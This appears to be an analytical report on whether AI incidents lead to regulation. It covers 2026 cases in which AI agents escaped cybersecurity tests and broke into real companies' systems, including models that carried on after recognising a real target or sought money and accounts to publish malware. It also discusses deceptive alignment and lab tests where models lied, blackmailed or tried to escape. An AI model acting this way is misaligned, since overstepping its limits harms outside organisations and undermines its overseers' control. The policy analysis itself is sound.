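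10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out Prime Minister Andy Burnham's plan for a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies. Burnham also cited a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which investigators were still examining. He asked companies to be open about risks and offered them the AI Security Institute's help with evaluations, but neither his request nor the proposed compact places a binding duty on anyone.

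In January, Narayan promised to act if evidence showed a need. By October he considered a British incident like Australia's "likely, if not inevitable", but he still announced no new duty on developers. The government accepted that the danger was real but had not agreed on what the law should do about it. This is the clearest test so far of a promise to tighten a light regime later.

### Two older bills in California

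California legislators introduced two bills on checking AI systems, SB 813 and AB 1405, in February 2025, 16 months before the Medicare breach, so neither was a response to the break-ins of 2026. The original SB 813, from Senator Jerry McNerney, would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, and developers with certified models would have gained some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405, from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have required AI auditors to register with the state and follow rules of conduct.

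The break-ins may have changed legislators' views of these bills in 2026, but they cannot have prompted the bills. As introduced, SB 813 relied on voluntary certification and AB 1405 regulated auditors. Neither bill placed a general safety duty on frontier developers.

### Were the quick laws narrow?

The months in the table run from the start of each harm, except for the Medicare breach, where they run from the government's disclosure in late September.

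| Harm | Legal response | Months | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake nudes of an American schoolgirl, October 2023 | Take It Down Act, May 2025 | 19 to signature | 4, for platforms |
| Sewell Setzer's death, February 2024 | California's SB 243, October 2025 | 19½ to signature, 22 to taking effect | 3 and 4, for companion chatbots |
| Grok images, from late December 2025 | UK offence of creating intimate images | About 1 to taking effect | None, because it binds users |
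| Grok images, from late December 2025 | EU ban | About 4 to approval, 11 to taking effect | 4, with the effect of 5 for undressing apps |
| Medicare breach, June 2026 | Australian plan for frontier developers | About 1½ to the plan | 1 |
| Agent break-ins, summer 2026 | UK plans of October | About 3 to the plans | 1 |

All the completed laws were narrow, and the two fastest both concerned sexual images. But a narrow subject did not guarantee speed, since SB 243 and the Take It Down Act each took more than a year and a half. The fast responses also built on existing measures, as Britain only had to bring an offence into force and the EU only had to add one clause to a package of amendments.

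Visible victims only partly explain which AI harms have changed the law. Hardly anyone will publicly defend making fake nudes of strangers, and a ban is easy to define. A duty to keep AI agents under control is harder to define, and it affects how the most powerful companies do their research. Even if the Medicare breach had hurt patients, a law on controlling agents would probably have taken longer to write than a ban on undressing apps.

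The break-ins are also much more recent. By 4 December, Australians had known about the Medicare breach for about ten weeks. Ten weeks after the Grok scandal began, the EU had no ban either, but it already had a bill under negotiation, while the Australian government had not published one.

Australia is the best evidence that broad rules don't require a harm with visible victims. Nobody lost money or health, yet within two months a government with a light-touch approach to AI promised to impose duties on a whole class of developers. California and New York are a different kind of exception, because both had passed laws for frontier developers before the summer of 2026 without any comparable disaster.

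None of the four light-touch national regimes had been replaced by 4 December. The United States and the United Kingdom had added prohibitions on sexual images but otherwise kept their regimes light. The EU already had a broad AI law, and the package that banned undressing apps also postponed many of that law's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or later. None of the new rules on sexual images and companion chatbots prohibited the kind of test in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

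## Would lawmakers and the public understand what an AI incident meant?

The Australian government learned of the Medicare breach only because OpenAI told it. An incident that nobody outside a company hears about cannot change the law, and even a famous one may not, because people also have to work out what it means. How clear an incident is depends on four questions:

- Did anyone notice the event?
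- Was AI the cause?
- Who was responsible?
- Does the event indicate a larger danger?

After the Elixir deaths of 1937, people disputed only the last question, and Congress acted on the FDA's answer rather than the manufacturer's. After an AI incident, people could also agree on the first three answers and still see no reason for a new law.

### The test breaches at Anthropic, Meta and Google

After OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model breaks into a practice network to retrieve a hidden piece of information. Their instructions described the network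 as a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security firm that built the exercises.

The most serious case involved Claude Opus 4.7. The fictional company it was assigned to attack shared its name with a real website, and in four runs the model attacked the real company, taking login details and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. A third model, which Anthropic used only for research, scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the target was real.

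Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software and equipment around a model. In an alignment failure, the model itself acts against its developer's intentions. Anthropic also pointed out that OpenAI's agents had exploited an unknown software flaw to get out of their test, whereas Claude had used a connection that was already open. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth break-in that the company's first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

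Meta confirmed a similar case on 5 August. It said in a statement in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) that Irregular had accidentally given a model internet access through a misconfiguration, and that the model had exploited a security flaw in an outside service. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites a source who said the model had also changed the other company's internal systems.

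Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, during another of Irregular's tests, but the public heard about it only in September, from the Wall Street Journal. Gemini guessed a password in one case and used login details it found in public online records in the other two. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) gives Google's explanation. The model had believed that the sites were part of its test and had stopped each time before doing further damage. Google saw no need to announce the matter because its safety checks had worked. The company also did not regard the behaviour as misalignment, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*

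Two of the first three questions have fairly good answers here. AI models carried out the attacks, and outsiders can name the developers and their contractor, though those companies might divide the blame differently. But outsiders noticed very little on their own. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected the intrusions, and Google confirmed its own case only after journalists reported it.

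### An engineering fault or evidence about the models?

There is a good case for treating these incidents as ordinary engineering faults. The developers had told the models to attack something and had told the Claude models, wrongly, that nothing they could reach was real. Practice networks often contain realistic details, so a convincing target did not clearly show that there had been a mistake. One contractor built all the tests, and Anthropic says the safeguards in its public products would have blocked what its models did. An NPR reporter (2026) attributed the Meta case to human error and said the model did not hack its way out. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, took the same view of the Google case. If they are right, the remedy is to check the connections before a test and monitor it while it runs.

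A faulty connection explains how the models reached real companies, but not what some of them did next. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 wrote early in its reasoning that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real, but then concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers' calendar gave the year as 2026. It needed an email address to open an account on the registry, so it looked for a phone number to register one, and then for money to pay for the number. Anthropic thought a human tester would probably have realised by then that this was no longer just an exercise.

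The September assessment put more emphasis on the models. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reports that Anthropic wrote of "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". In the fourth case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 considered in only 1% of its reasoning blocks that its target might belong to an outsider. But Anthropic was less worried about this case than about the others, because the model had accidentally broken the exercise and tried eight times to quit before attacking anyone.

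Anthropic's July figures can make the problem look tiny or serious. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that rate mostly reflects how seldom a model got into a real company's systems. The six runs show what models did once inside, and in only one did the model stop because it thought the target was real. Six runs of three different exercises are too few for a firm conclusion, as Anthropic acknowledges. The model that stopped was the newest of the three models, which is mildly encouraging, as is Gemini's record if Google's account is accurate.

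The incidents are therefore weak evidence that models want to escape, and better evidence that some models respond badly when they are unsure what is real. Lawmakers who saw the incidents only as an engineering fault might set standards for test sites, while those who also worried about the models' conduct might require developers to show how a model behaves before using it for anything risky, even internally.

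Senator Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat, quickly saw a larger danger. In a letter of 7 August, she told Meta that misconfigurations were "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure duties (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). But she also wrote of the models' "successful efforts" to get online from several test environments, which describes OpenAI's agents much better than Claude. Fortune (2026) similarly wrote that Claude models "broke out", although Anthropic said that none had deliberately tried to escape. Companies can easily rebut such exaggeration, and the rebuttal can distract from the more awkward question of why a model kept going.

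### Different lessons from one event

People often draw the lesson they already favoured from a disaster, as Florida's legislators did when they responded to the Parkland shooting by letting schools arm teachers. *Will there be warning shots?*, a 2025 web page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book against building superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans), applies this to AI. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon that killed a large part of the population, people could agree on the facts and still disagree about the response. Some would call for limits on AI. The AI companies might answer that the wrong people had got hold of it, and that they now had to hurry to build better defences against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked a model into helping, they might add that a smarter model would have seen through the trick.

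Lawmakers can respond strongly to an incident even if they misunderstand it. The same page gives the example of the United States responding to the attacks of 11 September 2001 by overthrowing the largely unrelated government of Iraq, which some officials had already wanted to do. Congress did something similar when it responded to thalidomide with Kefauver's efficacy requirement. Politicians who already favoured a ban on superintelligence could likewise use an accident with a much simpler system to push for one.

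Some campaigners for a pause in AI development therefore object when their allies hope that a disaster will bring them easy support. They expect a disaster to cause confusion. If an AI system running intensive-care machines in many hospitals killed several thousand patients, one hospital might blame a power cut and another a faulty update, while the family of a prominent patient might suspect murder. By the time investigators found the common cause, many people would have settled on another explanation or lost interest. On this view, a disaster persuades only those who already know what it would mean, so campaigners have to do the same slow work of persuasion whether or not one happens.

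This argument is convincing for events that happen in many places at once, where even the second question is hard to answer. It is less convincing for a break-in that a developer can trace through its own records, as OpenAI did within days of Hugging Face's announcement.

### Would an attack on a hospital or airport have changed more?

A rival argument from August 2026 puts less weight on whether people understand an incident and more on whom it harms. Most people saw the Hugging Face break-in as a problem between two AI companies. If the agents had disrupted a hospital, an airport or a government agency, even in a minor way, the victims would probably have sued and the story would have stayed in the news. People would then have demanded at least stricter rules on transparency, incident reporting and liability.

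Australia's response to the Medicare breach supports this argument. The WannaCry attack is evidence against it, because the attack disrupted British hospitals but led to no new duty on software companies. People want something done about harm they feel, but feeling it does not mean they know what the problem was. After an AI attack on a hospital, a government could reasonably decide that hospitals needed better security and leave AI developers alone.

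Opinion polls are little help in choosing between the two arguments. The AP-NORC poll on the pace of AI development came in September, after most of the disclosures, but a single poll cannot show whether they changed anyone's mind. Researchers could test for such an effect with a survey experiment, randomly assigning people to read an account of the Gemini case that blames the faulty test, an account that stresses what the model did, or no account at all. Differences between the groups in support for regulation would show how much the explanation matters. Changing the victim in the accounts from a technology company to a hospital would test the August argument in the same way.

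### Harms without a single event

Some AI harms never produce an event to interpret. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) calls these harms "standing conditions". They are continuing and individually small, are spread across a large population, and have no clear beginning or end. The paper's main example is psychological harm from chatbots. It cites OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts.

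Requiring a report whenever harm occurs works badly here, because the harm is always occurring. Regulators would either receive reports constantly or ignore the problem. Gomez and colleagues propose copying banks, which expect some fraud and raise the alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. A chatbot company would likewise report an abnormal rise in the rate or severity of harm. Companies would first have to agree on what to measure, since each now uses its own categories, and then measure it continuously.

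Counting news stories is no substitute. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, explain that a count of reported incidents mixes three things. In simplified form:

reported incidents = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms reported

If use of AI triples and the press becomes twice as likely to report each harm, the number of reported incidents rises sixfold even though the technology is no more dangerous than before. The count can also miss a real increase in danger if journalists lose interest.

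Self-driving cars are an exception. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions, and the state also has figures for the miles they drive, so researchers can calculate a collision rate per mile. Most AI products have no such figures, and people will accept weak substitutes. Abraham and colleagues describe a blog post from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, that called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, a Guardian headline presented the claim as the finding of a study.

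Scattered harms can still change the law if something makes them visible, such as an estimate of the total number of Grok images or the names of teenagers who died after talking to chatbots.

### What counts as an incident?

Even specialists disagree about which events count as AI incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared the definitions that databases and laws use.

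| Source of the definition | What it covers | Does harm have to occur? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment | No |
| AIAAIC Repository, another public database | A sudden event that becomes public and causes or could cause harm | No |
| OECD, a group of mostly rich countries | Harm to health, property, communities or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or violation of rights | Yes |
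| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or breach of fundamental rights law | Yes |
| California's SB 53, "critical safety incident" | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | Yes, except for deception |

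The differences affect which events count as incidents. Gemini's break-ins in May would not have met the AIAAIC definition until September, because nobody had made them public before then. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But as far as the companies have disclosed, the test breaches injured nobody and did not involve a model deceiving its developer, so they probably fall outside California's definition. New York's law for frontier developers uses the same definition.

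Records can also conflict even when people agree on a definition. The OECD's public monitor has two entries that apparently describe the same Meta case. *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) counts the changes to the other company's systems as harm to property. *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) states that there was no damage but still classifies the event as an incident. AI software wrote both summaries, so the contradiction may be an error, but a legislator who consulted the monitor would still find conflicting accounts of whether anyone had suffered harm.

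### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Reporting also requires someone to decide which incidents deserve urgent attention. Gomez and colleagues devised eight criteria for this and tried them on ten cases. The criteria cover:

1. whether AI was a cause;
2. whether the event falls within the rules' scope;
3. whether it is alarming enough to pass on at once, as when a developer loses control of a model;
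4. whether it belongs to a pattern;
5. the type and severity of the harm;
6. whether the harm crosses borders;
7. whether it is irreversible;
8. whether it was a near miss that exposed a wider weakness.

For each case, the researchers worked through the criteria in order, asked what evidence would have been available at the time, and then varied the details to see when the result changed. Five cases called for international coordination: a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Claude, the Grok images, psychological harm from chatbots, a group of Russian influence operations, and the deliberate seeding of AI training data with propaganda. Two called only for an alert: an exposed database on a platform for AI agents, and a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work. The researchers discarded the other three under the criteria, including an alleged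 plot to use the poison ricin in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part.

Gomez and colleagues identified four weaknesses in the EU's AI Act and SB 53. The laws mostly apply only after harm is confirmed, even for dangers such as stolen model weights, where the developer may never see the harm that follows. They treat each incident separately and so miss an accumulation of incidents. Some of their thresholds are hard to apply; for example, a developer cannot easily tell from its data whether it has infringed fundamental rights. Finally, the laws cover discrete events and leave out ongoing conditions.

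The study is a useful check on the wording of these laws, but it does not measure how many incidents they miss. The researchers chose the ten cases, wrote the criteria and judged the results themselves, and they acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. Their scoring is not entirely consistent. They write that the Grok images and the chatbot harms met the severity criterion, which requires a score of at least four out of five, but also that neither case scored above three in any single category of harm.

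### What reporting and investigation can add

A duty to report helps most with the first question. Developers usually see a dangerous event before anyone else and, as Gomez and colleagues note, have the least incentive to disclose it. Near misses deserve particular attention because no victim will come forward. International aviation rules require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame, which makes people more willing to speak. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

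Incident reports depend on good evidence. Sidhu and colleagues recommend keeping both technical records, such as an agent's actions and permissions, and organisational ones, such as who approved a test. They also cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents, so a company that relied only on software to find its failures could miss many of them.

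Investigation can establish the cause and who was responsible, but the fourth question is harder. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced it to a probable cause in the wiring, because they understood every part of the spacecraft. If Anyone Builds It contrasts them with AI developers, who cannot explain a model's misbehaviour in such detail and instead retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare. This limits investigators, but they can still learn a lot without examining the model's internals. They can repeat a test with one detail changed, for example by telling the model that it does have internet access, and see whether it still attacks. Blunt Rochester asked Meta whether it had run such experiments.

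The results will persuade more people if the investigators do not depend on the company. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's wider safety claims using only the company's internal report. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review but did neither. METR negotiated much broader access to investigate the test breaches. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, METR's investigators could read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who were free to share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and METR can extend it only if Anthropic agrees. A public investigator with legal powers would not need the company's permission to continue.

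## Would a serious incident come before a catastrophe?

A country that waits for an incident before regulating AI needs that incident to be small enough to survive and early enough to leave time for new rules. Some people who have studied the question expect a long run of minor failures before a catastrophe. Others think the most dangerous systems will show no sign of trouble until nobody can stop them.

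### Why weaker systems might fail first

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products and getting people to adopt those products. A method can improve quickly, but a hospital still has to test the product, retrain its staff and satisfy its regulator. Electricity did little to raise measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and working methods around it.

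Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will spread most slowly where mistakes do the most harm. They reviewed about 50 uses of software to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

On this view, organisations will try AI on minor tasks first, and its faults will show up there. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important. Real failures have also led to early corrections. After the 2010 "Flash Crash", in which automated trading may have played a part, regulators introduced new curbs on trading, including automatic pauses.

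Even their own essay contains exceptions to this pattern. A sepsis prediction tool from the company Epic did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It was already being used on patients when its faults emerged, though the harm was far from catastrophic.

Numbers favour an early warning too. In most fields small accidents greatly outnumber large ones, so the first serious one will probably be survivable.

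Some writers on AI risk think a serious incident would come before a catastrophe even if AI systems deliberately plotted against people, because the most overconfident system would act first. Suppose 1,000 such systems each estimate how many years they need to prepare, and their estimates centre on the right answer of ten years with a standard deviation of two. The lowest estimate would average about 3.5 years, so the first attack would come much too early and would probably fail. With ten systems the lowest estimate averages 6.9 years, and with three it averages 8.3. But this calculation assumes the systems make independent mistakes. A thousand copies of one model would tend to make the same mistake, so they might behave more like three systems than a thousand.

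### Why there might be no warning

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book the website If Anyone Builds It accompanies, argue that a superintelligence would not warn humanity. An AI able to kill everyone would not make the clumsy mistakes that let people shut it down in time. Any disaster that people survive would therefore almost certainly come from a much weaker system, and people could easily dismiss it as unrelated to superintelligence.

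Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that the harm an AI can do grows in proportion to its ability. They say an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet. The danger could go from negligible to total over a short period of progress, with little intermediate harm for a legislature to react to.

A system might also hide its faults. If training has left it with a goal that its developers would want to remove, and it can predict that they will retrain it if it misbehaves, then it serves that goal best by behaving well until no one can stop it. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. It undermines the argument about the robot, because a safe system and a deceptive one would both pass every low-stakes test, so the owner could not tell which they had.

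Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem. They argue that developers can inspect their own systems and use other AI systems to detect deception, and that defences such as secure networks can limit the damage if detection fails. The events of 2026 give this reply mixed support. OpenAI's agents left tens of thousands of messages on a shared board, which an AI patiently hiding its plans would not do. But in May an OpenAI team noticed one of the agents using that board, and the company still failed to prevent the July attack.

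The two sides also disagree about where the danger begins. Narayanan and Kapoor think it comes mainly from deployment, so they find slow adoption reassuring. But an unreleased research model drove the attack on Hugging Face, and slow adoption by customers could not have prevented that. The blogger Zvi emphasises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that AI companies keep internal models more powerful than anything they sell ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development). A developer can give a new model difficult work long before customers such as hospitals or banks know about it. Capability can therefore advance faster than deployment, and the first faults that outsiders see may come from a system that is already very capable. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts only that AI's effects may arrive gradually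 "at first".

Criminals and hostile states can use AI without waiting for organisations to adopt it, as Kapoor and Narayanan accept in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They argue that misuse is not a cause for alarm because defenders can use the same tools to find and fix weaknesses, and often know their own systems better than an attacker does. But they acknowledge that schools, hospitals and power grids are currently poorly defended.

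Narayanan and Kapoor's first essay also leaves out military AI, where adoption has been faster. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, an essay that supports halting work on more capable general-purpose AI, estimates that 80,000 American personnel use the Maven Smart System, which helps to select targets. Adding language models made targeting about five times as fast. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, but they conceded that if it happened, regulators might be too late to intervene.

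Finally, the first large event might itself be irreversible, or might leave governments unable to respond. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* considers a severe pandemic that someone causes with the help of AI. The disease would overwhelm governments, while AI companies might carry on almost as before. By the time officials could think about AI again, the chance to regulate it might have passed. The essay does not call this the most likely outcome, but it concludes that it is "quite plausible" that no warning shot will produce an adequate response.

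The July break-in supports part of each case. It happened inside a developer, where slow adoption offers no protection, but it was also a fairly early failure with limited damage. It is good evidence that some failures will come before a catastrophe, but much weaker evidence that a future system capable enough to wait would also fail early.

### A simple model

A small calculation can show which of these disagreements matter most. It is an illustration and not a forecast, because nobody knows the real values. It uses four quantities:

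- *r* is the number of serious AI incidents in an average year;
- *p* is the fraction of them that are catastrophic;
- *q* is the chance that any one of the others triggers a regulatory upgrade;
- *L* is the regulatory lag in years.

If incidents occur randomly and independently at a steady average rate of *r* a year, catastrophes occur at a rate of *pr* and incidents that trigger an upgrade occur at a rate of (1 − *p*)*qr*. The chance that an upgrade-triggering incident comes first is the second rate divided by the sum of the two. The *r* cancels, leaving (1 − *p*)*q* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

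The country must then get through the lag without a catastrophe. The chance of that is exp(−*prL*), the standard formula for no events in a given period. Multiplying the two gives the chance that an upgrade takes effect before any catastrophe:

chance = [(1 − p)q / (p + (1 − p)q)] × exp(−prL)

The table assumes two serious incidents a year and a two-year lag, close to the 22 months between Sewell Setzer's death and the date California's chatbot law took effect.

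| *p* | *q* | Upgrade triggered before a catastrophe | No catastrophe during the lag | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| 1% | 5% | 83% | 96% | 80% |
| 10% | 30% | 73% | 67% | 49% |
| 10% | 5% | 31% | 67% | 21% |

Whether new rules come before a catastrophe depends most on the fraction of incidents that are catastrophic. If it is 1%, even a government that responds to only one incident in twenty will probably have new rules in time, but if it is 10%, a government that responds to nearly one in three has about an even chance.

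Faster lawmaking helps, but its benefit is limited. With *p* at 10% and *q* at 30%, cutting the lag from two years to six months raises the chance from 49% to 66%. Eliminating the lag raises it only to 73%, because the catastrophe may still come before any incident that prompts the government to act.

More frequent incidents do not improve the odds that a serious incident will come before a catastrophe. They bring the regulatory upgrade sooner, but they bring the catastrophe sooner in the same proportion and make a catastrophe during the lag more likely. Extra incidents help only if they are of a kind that rarely becomes catastrophic.

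With two serious incidents a year and no new rules, a *p* of 1% means a catastrophe every 50 years on average, and a *p* of 10% means one every five years. The 10% figure is pessimistic, but some people consider such a risk realistic. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which published *'Warning shots' for AI*, thinks that losing control of powerful AI could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years.

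### How rare are the largest incidents?

One way to choose *p* is to assume that the severity of incidents follows a power law. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in severity makes incidents rarer by the same factor. If a serious incident kills at least *s* people and a catastrophe kills at least *c*, the fraction of serious incidents that are catastrophes is:

p = (s/c)^a

The exponent *a* sets how quickly large incidents become rare. Suppose *s* is 100 deaths and *c* is one million, so *s/c* is 1/10,000. If *a* is 0.5, incidents ten times as deadly are about 3.2 times rarer, and *p* is 1%. If *a* is 0.25, they are about 1.8 times rarer, and *p* is 10%. These are the two values in the table. If *a* were 1, only one serious incident in 10,000 would be a catastrophe.

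A modest change in *a* therefore changes the chance from 93% to 49%, and learning the value of *a* from experience would be slow. The standard error of an estimate from *n* incidents is roughly *a*/√*n*, so telling 0.25 from 0.5 with reasonable confidence takes about 16 incidents that each kill at least 100 people. At two a year, that would take eight years. If the true *p* is 10%, there is an 81% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁶) that at least one of the 16 will be a catastrophe.

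The threshold for a serious incident also matters. The break-ins of 2026 killed nobody, so none would count as serious here. A world with two AI incidents a year that each kill 100 people is much more dangerous than the world of December 2026. If every incident with at least one death counted, then with *a* at 0.25 there would be about three times as many incidents and *p* would fall to about 3%, but the frequency of catastrophes would not change. The wider definition improves the country's prospects only if smaller incidents also lead governments to act.

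Applying a power law also requires assuming that large disasters come from the same process as small ones, only less often. Yudkowsky and Soares would reject that assumption for a takeover by a superintelligence, which they see as a different kind of event from an accident with a weaker system. If they are right, we can learn almost nothing about the largest danger from a long record of small accidents.

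Narayanan and Kapoor would object to this calculation for another reason. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of past crashes, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules. Neither method works for an AI catastrophe, so they think any probability for one is only somebody's opinion. That is a good reason not to quote 93% or 21% as a finding. The calculation is still useful for checking a policy of waiting, because anyone who thinks the policy is safe should be able to say roughly what values they are assuming.

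### What the model leaves out

The fraction of incidents that are catastrophic may rise over time. More capable systems can do more damage when they fail, and people will probably trust them with more. If *p* starts at 1% and doubles every year, with the other values as in the first row of the table, the chance of having rules in time falls from 93% to about 67%. In that case, early incidents are the most useful for prompting rules, because they are the least likely to be catastrophic.

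Governments may also become more responsive as incidents accumulate, as Congress did when WorldCom followed Enron. If *q* in the last row of the table starts at 5% and rises by five percentage points with each incident, the chance of having rules in time rises from 21% to about 40%. But people can also get used to incidents. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* lists surprise among the conditions for an effective warning and predicts that a gradual increase in AI-assisted hacking would surprise few people. It mentions a cyberattack that disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, though nobody had confirmed that AI played a role. If such attacks get slightly worse each year, the public may never reach a point where it demands action.

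The model also counts any upgrade that takes effect as a success, even though the new rules may be weak or aimed at the wrong danger. For example, a reporting duty for chatbots would count as an upgrade but would do very little to stop an AI-assisted pandemic. If only half of upgrades would prevent the catastrophe, the 49% in the third row falls to about 24%, unless the government has time to try again.

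### Regulatory lag and the pace of AI

AI keeps improving during the time it takes to make a law. METR measures this with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for the tasks a model completes half of the time. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's account of METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November. By that account, the best models now have a time horizon of about one working week, and it is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

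If task length doubles every *d*, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) over a lag of *L*. The table shows the results for a two-year lag, starting from one-week tasks.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in two years | Task length after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), full series | 196.5 days | 13 times | About 3 months |
| The same, since 2023 | 130.8 days | 48 times | About 1 year |
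| Trend before the November update | About 4 months | 64 times | Over 1 year |
| November 2026 update, as Faisal reports it | 3.6 months | About 100 times | About 2 years |

On the newest figure, a legislature that took two years to respond to an incident would be regulating systems that could handle tasks about 100 times as long as the systems that prompted the law could. With a one-year delay, the tasks would be ten times as long. Nuclear reactors changed very little in the five months between the Chernobyl explosion and the two conventions that followed it, but AI's time horizon can now more than double in that time.

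The pace could increase further. METR examined Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's Spanish-language report *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but called that number very uncertain.

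AI that can complete tasks 100 times longer may not be 100 times more dangerous, because the trend describes tasks that a computer can check automatically, for example by testing whether a program runs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports much weaker results on tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that extrapolations of METR's chart badly overstate what AI can do in practice. It cites internal data from OpenAI and Google, where AI completes much shorter tasks in real work. At OpenAI, the length of these tasks also grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

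Naam's evidence is a strong reason to doubt that AI will soon run a company or a research programme unaided. It is less reassuring about hacking, the skill behind the incidents of 2026. AI is improving fastest at tasks whose results are easy to check, and an attacker can easily check whether a break-in has worked.

New abilities also spread quickly once one company has them. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the most capable models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. They use this to argue against relying on restrictions, but it is also a problem for anyone who plans to regulate after an incident. If a developer's newest model caused the incident, similar models might be free to download before a law covering that developer took effect. A regulator can order a company to change its own systems, but it can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

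### Warnings that need no harm

Near misses and published test results could prompt an upgrade before a catastrophe, because they can arrive before anyone is harmed. In the model, they add chances of an upgrade without adding catastrophes. If the last row of the first table also included five near misses a year, each with a 2% chance of triggering an upgrade, the chance of having rules in time would rise from 21% to about 33%. Frequent warnings can therefore help even if governments ignore nearly all of them.

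It is hard to say whether 2% is too high or too low. If Anyone Builds It describes the response to earlier laboratory results as a collective shrug. In tests, models had lied, attempted blackmail and tried to escape from their servers. But they did so only some of the time and in artificial situations, so anyone who wanted to dismiss the results could say the models were playing a role. According to the website, each later attempt will probably attract less notice because the story will no longer be new.

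Industrial accidents have a similar history. *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* gives the example of steel plant explosions, after which investigators always find a string of earlier warnings. Nothing terrible happened immediately after each warning, so people concluded that the danger was exaggerated. A near miss is evidence that something can go wrong, but people with a reason to carry on will emphasise that the damage was limited.

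The break-ins of 2026 prompted inquiries in Congress and a promise of a new law in Australia, but by 4 December neither had led to stronger regulation of frontier developers.

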